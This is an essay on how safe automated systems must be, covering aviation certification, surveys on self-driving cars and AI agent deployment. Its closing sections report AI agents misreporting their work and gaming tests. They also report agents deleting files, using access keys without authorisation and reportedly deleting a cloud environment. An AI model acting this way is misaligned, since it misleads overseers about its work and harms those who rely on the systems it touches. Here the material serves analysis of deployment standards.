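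The figure thus began as a comparison with existing aircraft and became a fixed target because regulators kept it as flying got safer. It also depends on the assumed number of possible failures. An aircraft with 500 possible catastrophic failures, each exactly at the limit, would exceed the total allowance fivefold. The FAA does not treat its figures as goals for the accident rate, and a manufacturer whose calculations for a failure meet them may still not comply if experience shows that the failure happens.

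The overall record is nevertheless very good. IATA, the airlines' trade body, counted seven fatal accidents in about 40 million flights in 2024. At roughly two hours a flight, that is about one fatal accident per 11 million flight hours from all causes, including pilot error and weather. The British regulators had allowed about the same rate for accidents caused by faulty systems alone.

### Approval without three billion hours of testing

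By the rule of three, proving the target by testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophic failure, more than all the world's airlines fly in 35 years.

Approval therefore relies mainly on the design. No single failure is allowed to cause a catastrophe, so engineers add backups and calculate how often a component and its backups would fail together. If the main component fails once per million hours and its backup is out of action, undetected, one thousandth of the time, the main component will fail without a working backup once per billion hours.

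This multiplication is valid only if the failures are independent. If a fire or a shared design error disabled both components once per 10 million hours, the aircraft would miss the target by a factor of about 100. Manufacturers have to search for such common causes. The FAA also expects them to eliminate significant hidden failures as far as practical with current technology, so airliner certification combines a fixed target with part of a best achievable standard.

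Software needs a different kind of evidence because it does not wear out like a pump, and two copies of the same program contain the same mistakes. The FAA accepts that nobody can test every state of a complex system, so it lets manufacturers rely on "development assurance". Manufacturers write down what the system must do, check that these requirements are correct and complete, and verify that the design meets them. This process has to be more rigorous when a failure would have worse consequences.

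In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose aviation as a model for AI regulation and cite the one-in-a-billion figure as proof that regulators can set measurable limits for highly complex systems. Regulators can set such limits, but the evidence that software meets them is mostly about how engineers developed it. An AI regulator that copied the number would still need some equivalent of aviation's software development process.

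### Software that learns from data

Engineers can trace each part of a conventional program to a written requirement, but they can't do this for a neural network that has learned to recognise runways from photographs, because no part of it corresponds to "a runway in fog". How well it recognises runways in fog depends largely on the photographs used to train it. In a paper for other regulators, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA, 2026) lists this traceability problem along with sensitivity to changed conditions and the risk that people trust the system too much or too little.

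Mathematicians can prove some properties of small networks, but Levy and Perl say the calculations become unmanageable beyond a few thousand neurons. They recommend a statistical method that makes small random changes to a network's inputs and estimates how often the network goes wrong. On 300-neuron networks designed to avoid aircraft collisions, the estimates came within 1% of the exact answers and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact calculations took hours.

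That is still a long way from one in a billion. The method uses Hoeffding's inequality to limit the error in its overall estimate, which requires about 1.84 ÷ *e*² samples for a margin of error *e* at 95% confidence. A margin of one in a thousand takes 1.8 million samples, while one in a billion takes nearly two billion billion. A test with no failures would need only three billion, which a computer might manage. But the samples would all be variations on inputs somebody had chosen, so the test could miss a kind of situation nobody thought to include.

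In November 2025 EASA published its first proposed rules for AI in aircraft and other parts of aviation. EASA would require evidence about the training data, the system's robustness, the information it gives users and the role of the people overseeing it. It would also expect monitoring to continue in service. According to *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (Ryan, 2026), the proposal covers systems that assist or cooperate with people. In June 2026 EASA published draft guidance on more kinds of AI, including reinforcement learning (in which a system learns by trial and error), and on "advanced automation" that may operate with no person present. As of September, EASA had not yet responded to comments on its first proposal. A second proposal was due, which would apply the general rules to particular areas of aviation.

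EASA insists that introducing AI "cannot lower safety expectations", but it requires less evidence when the risk is lower. For example, an AI tool may not need its own approval if people independently check everything it produces.

The FAA's 2024 roadmap for AI safety also favours gradual introduction, starting with lower-risk uses. It distinguishes systems that stop learning before they enter service from those that keep changing in use, which are harder to approve because the evidence may no longer describe the system that is flying. Ryan (2026) reports in *FAA, EASA To Streamline Advanced Aviation Approvals* that the two agencies plan regular reviews of their joint work on certification and flight deck automation.

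None of this shows that learned software can meet the one-in-a-billion target on its own. For now, designers can avoid the problem by giving the software a limited role or by pairing it with a conventional program that blocks dangerous outputs. If a network produced a dangerous output once per 10,000 hours and the conventional program missed one in 100,000 of them, the combination would meet the target. But someone would have to define "dangerous" precisely enough to program it.

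### The airlines' duty

American law describes the airlines' obligation in stronger terms than ALARP. Section 44701 of Title 49 of the US Code requires the FAA, when it makes safety rules, to consider an airline's duty to provide "the highest possible degree of safety in the public interest". Read literally, "highest possible" would rule out weighing safety against cost, but "in the public interest" gives the FAA some discretion. The agency must also consider the differences between airlines and other kinds of flying.

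In 2005 the FAA used this discretion when it decided not to require separate child seats for babies, who may travel on a parent's lap. The seats would have made flying safer for babies. But some families would have had to buy another ticket and might have driven instead, which is more dangerous. Even under the strictest wording, the regulator had to consider how people would travel if flying cost more.

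### One pilot at the controls in cruise

Regulators use another benchmark when a manufacturer wants to replace part of a pilot's work. The new arrangement must offer an "equivalent level of safety", meaning it is at least as safe as the present one. EU rules require two pilots at the controls of every jet on commercial flights. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise on long flights while the other sleeps, which could reduce the number of pilots on board. EASA would allow this only if it met the equivalent safety standard.

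Rutten, Zon and Roelen (2025), in *Final Report on Risk Assessment for eMCOs and SiPOs*, compared the two arrangements for EASA. The project reviewed earlier research, surveyed European pilots, interviewed manufacturers and ran experiments in Airbus A320 and A350 simulators. The working assumption was that the second pilot would be away for about 150 minutes. Pilots already nap in their seats, but for no more than 45 minutes.

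Rutten and colleagues concluded that nobody can currently demonstrate an equivalent level of safety. A second pilot notices many things that present equipment would miss or detect too late:

- **Illness and fatigue.** In one simulation study, a colleague took an average of 90 seconds to notice that a pilot was incapacitated. No single instrument detects every form of incapacitation. In the simulator, 80% of crews reported high levels of fatigue during the solo period, and several pilots thought they had briefly fallen asleep.
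- **Mistakes.** One pilot flying alone made an error in choosing an airport for a diversion, and the crew corrected it only after the second pilot returned.
- **Waking up.** A pilot's thinking can be impaired for up to 35 minutes after sleep. In an emergency the pilot would probably step in sooner, whatever the rules required. After a sudden loss of cabin pressure at 35,000 feet, a sleeping pilot might have only 15 seconds to wake and put on an oxygen mask.

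There was also a more ordinary problem, since healthy pilots need the toilet a little more than every two hours on average.

Some results did not favour two pilots. Crews whose rest period had been cut short handled a simulated engine fire as well as other crews did, although the resting pilot was already awake when the fire began. Manufacturers had not given the researchers details of the systems they planned to add. The study therefore found that the new arrangement has not been proven as safe, but did not prove that it is more dangerous. EASA limits the conclusion to current cockpits.

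The project's figure for sudden incapacitation shows how reliable the new systems would have to be. Rutten and colleagues put the probability of sudden and complete incapacitation at about one in a million for pilots aged 55 to 65. If that is an hourly rate, a lone pilot would be incapacitated 1,000 times as often as a catastrophic failure is allowed to occur. The automation and the pilot being woken would have to prevent a disaster in at least 999 of every 1,000 cases.

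EASA now wants manufacturers to develop a "Smart Cockpit" that reduces workload and monitors the crew, and to prove its benefits with two pilots first. But this would make two-pilot flights safer too, so regulators would have to decide which two-pilot flights to use as the baseline. Here are some invented figures for 100 million long-haul flights:

| Arrangement | Fatal accidents |
|---|---|
| Two pilots, today's cockpit | 10 |
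| Two pilots, smart cockpit | 5 |
| One pilot in cruise, smart cockpit | 9 |

Flying with one pilot meets the standard if the baseline is today's operations, as EASA specifies, but not if the baseline is two pilots with the same new equipment.

A best achievable standard might not require a second pilot. Suppose that keeping two pilots at the controls prevents four accidents over 100 million flights, and that each accident would kill 300 people. The second pilot then saves 1,200 lives. At an extra $2,000 a flight, the total cost is $200 billion, or about $167 million per life saved. A regulator that valued a life at $13 million and multiplied the benefits by 10, as in the strictest ALARP calculations, would require spending at most $130 million per life. Requiring one pilot to be as safe as two in the same cockpit is therefore stricter than ALARP here, because it does not allow lower costs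 to justify higher risk.

In September 2026, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) withdrew permission to fly certain Cessna Citations, which are smaller jets, with a single pilot. It did so because of safety concerns and "widespread noncompliance" with its conditions (Godlewski, 2026, *FAA Pulls Citation Single-Pilot Authorization*).

### The Boeing 737 MAX

The reduced-crew study tested how people would respond when something went wrong. Boeing relied on an assumption about this when it designed the 737 MAX, whose software could push the nose down because of one faulty sensor. Boeing expected pilots to recognise the movement as a familiar malfunction and counter it within about four seconds, so it rated an unintended activation in normal flight as "major" rather than catastrophic. Because of that rating, the rule that no single failure may cause a catastrophe did not apply, and the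 software could depend on one sensor.

In practice, the faulty sensor set off several warnings at once. The software also pushed the nose down again after the pilots had corrected it, and their manuals did not mention the software. According to a 2020 report by the US House transportation committee, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than 10 seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

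If the sensor fails once per 100,000 hours, meeting the one-in-a-billion target requires that no more than one in 10,000 such failures end in a crash. The fault occurred on three known flights. Two of them crashed, killing 346 people. On the other, an off-duty pilot who happened to be in the cockpit helped the crew regain control.

After the Lion Air crash in October 2018, the FAA first ordered airlines to add instructions for pilots to the flight manual while Boeing worked on the software. The FAA estimated that without a correction there could be about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. An Ethiopian Airlines aircraft crashed less than five months after the Lion Air crash, and regulators around the world then grounded the 737 MAX.

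Boeing's revised software for the 737 MAX compares two sensors and no longer pushes the nose down repeatedly. The aircraft already carried both sensors, so the original design would have failed a best achievable standard. But the FAA kept the aircraft grounded for 20 months, so even a modest correction can take a long time when regulators need convincing evidence that it works.

ECA, the European pilots' association, blames commercial pressure for wrong decisions in the aircraft's design and certification. This is compatible with the engineering explanation, because airlines wanted to avoid retraining their pilots and Boeing had promised they could.

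Levy and Perl write that no commercial crash has been attributed to a failure of software certified under the industry's standard, DO-178. This can be true of the 737 MAX crashes only in the narrow sense that the software did what its dangerous specification required. An AI system could likewise pass every test of its requirements and still cause harm that the requirements failed to rule out.

The FAA's 2024 guidance, which carries out an instruction Congress gave after the crashes, is stricter about assumed crew responses. Manufacturers must verify that a warning will appear, and that the crew will recognise it and can reasonably be expected to act in time. But the FAA still does not consider it feasible to calculate the probability of crew error. If the warning is recognisable and the workload is not excessive, the manufacturer may treat the correct response as certain. A calculated risk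 of one in a billion can therefore depend on counting the crew's failure rate as zero. Anyone who relies on human oversight to make an AI system safe should measure how often the overseer catches the fault.

### What made the standard affordable

Airlines around the world fly a small number of models, so manufacturers can spread the cost of safety over many passengers. Suppose a manufacturer spends $1 billion on the safety analysis of a new model and sells 5,000 aircraft. If each carries 150 passengers on four flights a day, 350 days a year for 25 years, the analysis costs about 4 cents per passenger. A maker of light aircraft that spent 1% as much and sold 1,000 aircraft would have to add $10,000 to the price of each to recover the cost.

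Light aircraft lack this advantage. American private flying has about one fatal accident per 100,000 hours, roughly 100 times the worldwide airline rate. Amateur pilots and simpler aircraft explain much of the difference, but the FAA also sets less demanding design rules for small aircraft, partly because their owners could not pay for an airliner's safeguards.

The aviation industry also learns a lot from each failure. American airlines must report accidents and certain serious incidents to the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates them. The board does not regulate the industry, so it can criticise the FAA as well as manufacturers. Pilots can report their own mistakes confidentially to a programme run by NASA. When investigators find a dangerous fault in an aircraft model, the FAA can order every American operator of that model to correct it.

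These conditions developed alongside better engines, navigation and training, so the accident record cannot show how much each contributed. Other uses of AI share some of these conditions.

| Condition | Robotaxis | Medical AI | General-purpose AI models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few designs that change slowly | Few designs, frequent updates | Many products, some changes need new approval | Few leading models, frequent new versions |
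| Mandatory reporting | Crashes but not mileage in the US | Serious harm, if someone notices it | Little reporting of ordinary failures |
| Independent investigation | Yes, for selected incidents | No American equivalent of the safety board | No established equivalent |
| Corrections for every copy | Yes, if the company controls the fleet | Often depends on hospitals installing them | Yes on the developer's servers, no for downloaded copies |

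Robotaxis come closest, but their frequent updates make airline-style approval expensive. Aircraft manufacturers must at least assess how any modification affects the existing safety analysis. If reassessing a robotaxi's software cost $10 million and the company updated it every week, it would spend $520 million a year on reassessment. The company could update less often, but known faults would then stay in place longer. Alternatively, it could separate the safety-critical software from the parts that change often.

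General-purpose models also lack a defined list of functions and the ways each could fail, which aircraft engineers have from the start. EASA asks developers to state what an AI system is for, the conditions it may operate in and what people should not use it for. A company could do this for a model that only checks invoices, and then decide which errors would be serious and how often each may occur. It can't do the same for a model that customers may use for almost anything.

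## Should public demand for safer machines raise the standard?

In surveys, most people say they want machines to be much safer than the people they would replace. If regulators followed these answers, they would reject many systems that pass a human baseline. Whether they should depends on why people give these answers and how well the answers predict what people accept in practice.

### Four to five times as safe

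Liu, Yang and Xu (2019) surveyed 499 people in Tianjin, China, for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* and found that self-driving cars would have to be four to five times as safe as cars with human drivers to be equally accepted. They randomly assigned about half the respondents to questions about human driving and the rest to questions about self-driving cars. Each question described a risk, such as one road death a year for every 10,000 people. Respondents could choose "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" or "fully accept" (Insurance Journal, 2018). The researchers calculated the four-to-five-times figure by fitting a curve to each group's answers and comparing the risks that equal shares of the two groups would accept.

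Liu, Wang and Vincent, in *Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea. The table gives yearly road deaths per million people.

| | China | South Korea |
|---|---|---|
| Risk that half would accept from human drivers | 2.1 | 10 |
| Risk that half would accept from self-driving cars | 0.5 | 2.2 |
| Ratio between the two | 4.2 | 4.5 |
| Actual risk on the roads | 188 | 85 |

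The actual risk is about 90 times what half the respondents would accept from human drivers in China, and more than 8 times in South Korea. A regulator who took these answers literally would have to ban human drivers. The ratio between the risks people say they accept from human drivers and from machines is more believable than the risks themselves, because whatever makes people understate the risk they tolerate probably affects their answers about both. But the ratio also depends on the type of harm, and for injuries it averaged only 2.4 in China.

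Liu, Wang and Vincent then told 120 young Koreans about a self-driving taxi five times as safe as the average human driver. They rated the acceptability of its risk at about 4.6 out of 10, the same as other participants had rated an average human taxi driver's. The researchers see this as confirmation. But a self-driving taxi only as safe as the average driver had scored 4.0, so the fivefold improvement added just about 0.6 points. Nobody tested a taxi twice as safe, which might have scored nearly as well.

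### People who think they drive better than average

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, studied why people demand safer machines. In their national survey of 1,745 Americans, only 11% said they would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver, the level at which RAND's modelling supported launching.

The median respondent thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. In a second survey, of 896 people, the median respondent claimed to be safer than 76% of American drivers. Most of them must have been wrong, since only 24% of drivers can be that safe relative to the rest. In both surveys, people who rated their own driving more highly also demanded safer cars.

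Still, a driver can want a car that is much safer than average without being overconfident. If a reckless minority causes a large share of crashes, most drivers crash less often than average. A careful driver who crashes at two thirds of the average rate would have about 35% more crashes after switching to a car that was 10% safer than average.

The third study tested whether overconfidence causes the demand for safer machines. The researchers told about half of 1,925 online participants that most people overrate themselves, including as drivers. This lowered these participants' average rating of their own driving from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also demanded less of a human driver working for a ride-hailing company, but not significantly less of a self-driving car. Overconfidence therefore seems to explain little of what people demand of machines, even though the two are correlated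 in surveys.

Much of the demand isn't about machines at all. On average, participants in the third study wanted a self-driving car to be safer than 79% of drivers, and a human driver to be safer than 68%. The demand on the car is 29 points above the median driver, and 18 of those points also apply to a stranger at the wheel. (These percentiles can't be converted into a multiple like Liu, Yang and Xu's, because being safer than 79% of drivers doesn't mean having 79% fewer crashes.)

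### What changed minds in the British workshops

People who answer surveys have usually given the subject little thought. The British government therefore commissioned six workshops on the careful and competent driver, the benchmark in its draft safety principles. The Department for Transport's *Statement of safety principles public perceptions research* (2026) reports that 84 drivers and non-drivers in Leicester, Stirling and rural Norfolk discussed casualty figures, questioned an expert and sorted evidence.

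The share of participants who considered the benchmark reasonable for judging automated cars rose from 38% beforehand to 73% afterwards. Most of the change came from undecided people, whose share fell from 45% to 17%, while the share who rejected the benchmark fell from 17% to 11%. Participants accepted the benchmark only once they understood that it was stricter than average driving, a point the organisers illustrated with a chart of driving quality.

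Ministers should be careful about relying on the 73%. The Department for Transport's *Public perceptions on the safety of automated vehicles* (2026) describes "careful and competent" as the legal test of safe driving, which ordinary motorists have to pass. Yet the workshop report recommends telling the public that the benchmark matches only the very best drivers. Most drivers in the workshops thought most British drivers already met it. Support might fall if the public learned that a car could pass by driving like a sober, attentive commuter. The workshops also had no comparison group, so nobody can tell how much of the change came from the chart and how much from the casualty figures or the expert.

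Participants expected automated cars to do better than people wherever computers have an advantage, such as in reaction time and all-round vision. Some also expected the cars to learn from each other. These expectations are closer to a best achievable standard than to a fixed multiple of human safety, because they depend on what the machine can do. Others were more lenient. One non-driver in Leicester pointed out that we don't ban everyone from driving after one accident, and thought automated cars deserved the same chance.

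When asked which evidence of safety they would trust most, 35 of the 84 chose independent certification or audits, 16 chose real-world crash data and 11 chose a comparison with a careful and competent driver. They distrusted information from manufacturers. They expected to need less proof once the cars were familiar, but some worried that companies would let standards slip after winning approval.

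### The same act by a person and a machine

In *How Humans Judge Machines*, Hidalgo, Orghian and colleagues (2021) tested how people react after something has gone wrong. They gave 5,904 Americans short stories in which either a person or a machine performed the same act, depending on the reader's group.

In one story, a tsunami threatens a town of 10,000 people, and the decision-maker can either save half of them for certain or attempt a full evacuation with a 50% chance of success. Readers judged an algorithm much more harshly than a politician when the evacuation failed, but judged the two about equally when they saved half the town for certain. Readers also judged a driverless car more harshly than a human driver when each swerved to avoid a falling tree and injured a pedestrian.

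But readers condemned a human manager more strongly than an algorithm for rejecting job applicants from an ethnic minority. In Scientific American's *Why We Forgive Humans More Readily Than Machines*, Hidalgo argues that this is because people judge "humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes". They excuse a person but not a machine for an accident because it is unintentional, whereas discrimination by a person looks intentional.

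Judging a single decision by its outcome can be unfair, since the failure of the algorithm's gamble didn't make it a worse choice. But most of the luck averages out across a large fleet, and a regulator should care about how many people the cars injure rather than what anyone intended. The results on discrimination are a reason not to let public reactions set the standard. Those reactions would make it stricter for accidents and more lenient for biased algorithms, even though some biased algorithms are easy to correct. Hidalgo and colleagues say that they describe how people judge machines, not how people should judge them.

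### The case that the demand is a bias

If people reject a safer system and keep using a more dangerous one, more of them get hurt. Lenskjold, Nybing and colleagues (2023), in *Should artificial intelligence have lower acceptable error rates than humans?*, asked radiology staff at a Copenhagen hospital what error rates they would accept from people and from AI when assessing knee arthritis on X-rays. The 44 respondents in the analysis accepted an average of 11.3% from people but only 6.8% from AI. In earlier tests, the hospital's AI had made errors in 13% of cases and human readers in 10–14%. Enforcing the staff's limit for AI would therefore return the work to people who make about as many mistakes.

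Shariff and colleagues also cite research on "betrayal aversion", a strong dislike of being harmed by something meant to protect us. In one experiment, people preferred a vaccine that failed 2% of the time to one that failed 1% of the time but had a 0.01% chance of causing harm itself. Among a million people, the preferred vaccine would leave 10,000 more unprotected to spare 100 from harm. That choice is hard to defend unless very few of the unprotected would have fallen ill. People who feel the same way about self-driving cars might reject a car for occasionally causing a crash, even if it prevents many more.

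Shariff and colleagues conclude that policymakers should resist the public's less rational biases but still take them into account. They suggest that companies talk less about safety and more about convenience, because grand promises make each crash feel like a betrayal.

### Reasons that survive reflection

**Control.** Lack of control can explain why we demand more of a taxi driver than of ourselves, but it explains little of why people demand even more of a self-driving taxi. A passenger in a self-driving taxi can't slow down in fog or refuse to overtake, but neither can a passenger in an ordinary taxi, except by asking the driver. Pedestrians never control the cars around them, whoever is driving. *Community Driving-Safety Deterioration as a Push Factor for Public Endorsement of AI* (2026) cites a 2018 study by Hulse and colleagues in which pedestrians and cyclists viewed automated vehicles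 more favourably than drivers did, as one would expect if control matters.

People may want machines to be safer than human drivers because a driver who kills someone can go to prison and software can't. But in a study by Hidalgo and colleagues, people who read about an offensive advertisement held the company more responsible if an AI system had designed it than if an employee had. People can therefore still find someone to blame, and a clear liability rule would address their concern more directly than a lower crash rate would.

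In *Women's perceptions and attitudes towards the use of AI in mammography*, a Swedish interview study, participants were much more tolerant of a radiologist's mistakes than of an AI system's. Most reasoned that to err is human, but two pointed out that an AI system could repeat the same error across many patients. That risk matters even if AI and humans cause the same average harm. Suppose human drivers cause 100 deaths every year, while an automated fleet causes 80 in nine years out of ten and 280 in the tenth, after a bad update. Both average 100 deaths a year, but a regulator could reasonably want to avoid the tenth year. It could require a lower average from the fleet, or make the company send each update to a few cars first.

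**Doubtful evidence.** Liu, Wang and Vincent told students that a human driver and a self-driving car were equally safe, but the students still trusted the car less. Statistically, this lower trust accounted for their lower acceptance of the car's risk. Fear did not, though it helped explain why they were less willing to ride. Perhaps they didn't believe the safety figure. A passenger might think there is an 80% chance that a company's stated crash rate is right and a 20% chance that the true rate is ten times as high. That passenger should expect 2.8 times the stated rate, so the company would have to claim that its car was 2.8 times as safe as a human driver for the passenger to consider them equally safe. This margin should shrink as independent evidence accumulates, which fits what the workshop participants said about needing less proof later.

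Liu, Wang and Vincent warn that lenient entry rules for self-driving cars could backfire if crashes make the public more afraid of the cars. American Automobile Association polls found that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in a self-driving car rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018, shortly after Uber's test car killed a pedestrian. Regulators have to plan for such reactions even if they think them irrational. But Liu, Wang and Vincent also accept that requiring cars to be four to five times as safe could deny them the driving experience they need to become that safe, and they do not propose their figures for immediate use in regulation.

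Proving that a car was four times as safe as the average American driver would also take about 1.1 billion miles without a death. Most of the reasons above support measures other than a stricter crash rate, such as independent audits, clear liability and gradual updates. Repeated faults are the best reason for a stricter rate, but the surveys provide no evidence of how much stricter it should be.

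### From survey answers to actual use

Licensing a self-driving car doesn't oblige anyone to ride in it. The 11% of Americans who would accept a car 10% safer than average could use it while everyone else waited, so the reluctance of the other 89% is not in itself a reason to ban it. Pedestrians and other drivers, however, can't opt out of sharing the road with it. A regulator should therefore give more weight to what they will accept than to what passengers want. Shariff and colleagues asked only about riding in the cars, not about sharing the road with them.

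Shariff and colleagues acknowledge that answers to hypothetical questions may differ from real behaviour, and mention anecdotes of nervous passengers who quickly relaxed. Waymo's passengers have already travelled long distances in its cars, but they chose to ride and may be unusually trusting. In the British workshops, most people in Leicester were willing to try an automated bus, while most drivers in Stirling wanted to see more data first.

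People may also object less to AI when a question makes them weigh it against accuracy. In *The acceptability to patients with macular disease to have retreatment decisions*, participants with an eye disease ranked different ways of deciding on their treatment. They cared much less about whether a person or an AI system made the decision than about the error rate and whether the result was checked, by either a human or an AI. Some commented that AI should not be used at all, but the overall rankings did not support that view.

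### How to tell bias from reason

Researchers could find out which reasons matter by changing one fact at a time. They could tell some participants that a car's crash rate came from the manufacturer, and others that an independent agency had confirmed it over a billion miles. If only the first group demanded more of the car than of a human driver, the extra demand would be mostly caution about weak evidence. Other versions could say that the company must compensate every victim, or that a fault could affect only a few cars at once. If the extra demand stayed the same in every version, it would look more like a bias, or a value the researchers had not considered.

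Researchers could also show participants the likely consequences of their answers. Someone who asks for a car five times as safe could see an estimate of the extra deaths during the wait for it, alongside the chance of a backlash, and then answer again. People who lower their demand probably hadn't considered those consequences. Those who keep it may have a considered preference, and a government would need a better reason than "bias" to overrule them.

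Organisers could easily improve the workshops in the same way by randomly choosing which groups learn that the benchmark is stricter than average driving, and giving all groups the same casualty figures and access to experts. With about 200 people in each version, they would have a good chance of detecting a difference as small as that between 60% and 73%.

An earlier British project offers a useful model for studying real behaviour. *Great self driving exploration* describes surveys of 450 people before a ride in a self-driving vehicle and 352 afterwards, and a national control survey of 4,027 people in areas without the trials. A ride-hailing company with both human drivers and robotaxis could go further by offering randomly chosen customers a robotaxi at different prices and with different safety information. Their choices would show how much extra safety people want when it means spending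 more money or time. To learn what pedestrians and cyclists accept, researchers would have to survey the same neighbourhoods before and after robotaxis arrive.

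## Whether to deploy AI agents that act on their own

Suppose a company's engineers make 10,000 changes a month to its software, and 4 of these changes destroy something the company or its customers needed. The company is considering having an agent, an AI system that takes actions itself, do the work instead. The agent would make 100,000 changes a month with 3 destructive errors per 10,000, or 30 in total. Making a backup before each deletion would cost little and let the company undo all but 10 of these errors.

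| Comparator | Agent without the backup | Agent with the backup |
|---|---|---|
| Human error rate: 4 per 10,000 changes | 3 per 10,000, go | 1 per 10,000, go |
| Human total: 4 errors a month | 30 errors, no-go | 10 errors, no-go |
| Best achievable standard | Cheap safeguard missing, no-go | No cheap safeguard missing, go |

### Error rate or total harm

The agent passes the test on error rate but fails the one on total errors only because it does ten times as much work as the engineers. If it made 10,000 changes, as they did, it would cause 3 errors to their 4 and pass both tests.

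Whether the extra errors should count against the agent depends partly on what the extra changes are worth. If a destructive error costs $20,000, the 26 extra errors cost $520,000 a month, so each of the 90,000 extra changes has to be worth about $6 to make up for them. With the backup, there are only 6 extra errors, so each extra change has to be worth about $1.30. The company gains from faster development, but its customers may lose their data, so a company that considers only its own finances could deploy an agent that does more harm than good.

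If the company doesn't want total harm to rise, it can limit how many changes the agent makes. Without the backup, the agent could make about 13,000 changes a month before it caused more than 4 errors. With the backup, it could make 40,000, which is still four times as many as the engineers make.

A fair comparison gives the engineers the same safeguards as the agent, and they could take backups too. If backups prevented two thirds of their errors, as they do for the agent, their error rate would fall to 1.3 per 10,000. The agent without a backup would then fail even the test it passed before, while the agent with one would still pass.

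### Would an employer fire Claude?

Few companies have error rates like these for their agents, so people often compare an agent with an employee more loosely. In an online discussion, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the forecast *AI 2027*, imagined a nonprofit that hires ten thousand copies of one worker, who thinks 50 times as fast as everyone else. In his scenario, recruits from the "Claude" family seem to do their jobs well about 98% of the time and seem to knowingly mislead their managers the other 2%. They also cheat on assignments more often than ordinary staff. For example, one finds the tests for its code and writes something that passes them without solving the problem. Kokotajlo thinks an employer would by now have fired a person who behaved like this.

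Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that Kokotajlo overrates human employees, who also mislead their managers and are better at not getting caught. He said senior staff often tell their bosses what they want to hear. Shah thought AI systems probably do cheat on assignments more often than people, but he was unsure, because people take care to hide it. He also argued that organisations' existing, imperfect ways of dealing with such behaviour can work much better on AI systems, because we have far more ways to correct and control them.

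Kokotajlo answered that organisations don't cope well with these problems. Nonprofits often drift from their mission as they grow, and he expects much faster workers to make this worse. Shah thought speed mattered less, since some companies and governments already employ 100 times as many people as others.

Neither of them had measurements, and the 2% is Kokotajlo's impression. If it is right, an employee who completed five tasks a day would mislead a manager about twice a month and might well be fired for it. An agent working 50 times as fast would mislead one five times a day.

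Shah was not sure what firing Claude would mean, because customers know about its faults and pay for it anyway. He accepted that almost nobody would use it if it were as expensive and slow as a person and otherwise performed the same. Buyers therefore tolerate conduct from an agent that they would not tolerate from an employee, because the agent is faster and cheaper. That may be sensible when the mistakes hurt only the buyer, but a regulator can learn little from it about mistakes that hurt other people.

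Shah's point about correcting AI systems is a reason to use them, but under the fixability argument it is also a reason to hold them to a stricter standard than employees.

### Agents that oversell their work

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, gave a more detailed account of such behaviour in 2026, based mostly on his work with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. He found that the models often exaggerated what they had done, played down problems, or stopped early and claimed to have finished. On some kinds of very hard task, Opus 4.6 cheated well over half the time. Less often, agents took actions nobody had authorised, such as deleting files or using access keys. Greenblatt would consider a human colleague who behaved this way pathologically dishonest, but he warned that traits that go together in people may not do so in AI systems.

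Greenblatt had not seen the models tell direct and obviously intentional lies. He suspected that training rewards work for looking successful when the people or programs grading it can't easily tell whether it is. He gave his agents unusually difficult work and let them run for a long time without supervision, so ordinary users probably see less of this problem. Opus 4.5 and 4.6 are no longer the newest Claude models, and he gave a 70% chance that the problem would shrink greatly within a year for tasks like his. He expected it to last longer where even experts struggle to judge the result.

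Some readers had seen the same thing. One reported that several times a week, Opus 4.6 broke something and then said the fault was already there, usually without checking. A reader who works at an AI company valued the account but thought it omitted some good news, for example that current models generally admit their mistakes when asked directly. Greenblatt agreed with that point. Another reader thought people in large organisations also exaggerate their work to win promotion, and that the habit might be easier to correct in AI systems.

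One reply was that an agent's repeated mistakes are hard to compare with an employee's. We call an employee who makes the same mistake 100 times careless or dishonest, but if 100 new employees each make it once and learn from it, we blame their inexperience. Copies of an agent fall in between. They make the same mistake because they are the same model, but a copy starting a new task may have no record of earlier tasks.

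Any human baseline is harder to apply when an agent overstates what it has done. Suppose a person completes 85 of 100 tasks and admits to failing the other 15. An agent completes 80 but reports that it finished all 100, and reviewers catch only half of the 20 failures. The agent appears to have completed 90 tasks, more than the person, when it actually completed fewer. This is a particular problem for Reed and colleagues' proposed test, in which experts judge whether a competent person would have done as well. The experts would need to check what the agent did rather than rely on its summary.

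### Amazon's cloud outage

Amazon has had to publicly defend an AI agent by comparing it with people. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that Kiro, Amazon's coding agent, had caused a 13-hour interruption at Amazon Web Services, the company's cloud business, in December 2025. The story, summarised in Engadget's *13-hour AWS outage reportedly caused by Amazon's own AI tools*, relied on four people familiar with the matter. Engineers had let Kiro make some changes, and it reportedly decided to "delete and recreate the environment" it was working on.

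Amazon replied that the cause was user error, specifically a misconfigured role (a set of access permissions). The interruption affected one service, a tool for tracking cloud spending, in one of the company's 39 regions, and no customers contacted Amazon about it. The company also denied the newspaper's claim of a second outage.

Amazon accepts that the interruption happened and, according to Gizmodo, called it a "coincidence that AI tools were involved". Both explanations could be true, since a badly configured role could have let an agent delete something it should not have touched. But outsiders can't check what Kiro did, because Amazon never published its internal report, according to TechRadar's *Recent AWS issues blamed on AI tools*.

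Amazon's main defence was that the same problem could have occurred with any developer tool or with manual work. Gizmodo objects that a person could have made the error but didn't. Neither argument establishes whether Kiro meets a human baseline, which depends on how often people and agents with the same permissions delete things by mistake. These rates can't be estimated precisely from one incident, which is statistically compatible with a true rate from about a fortieth of the observed rate to more than five times the observed rate.

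Amazon's actions came closer to the best achievable standard than its defence did. Although it considered the incident minor and not the AI's fault, it added safeguards, including mandatory peer review for access to production systems (the ones customers use). If a reviewer can stop a mistaken deletion with little effort, the review is worthwhile whether a person or an agent proposed the deletion.

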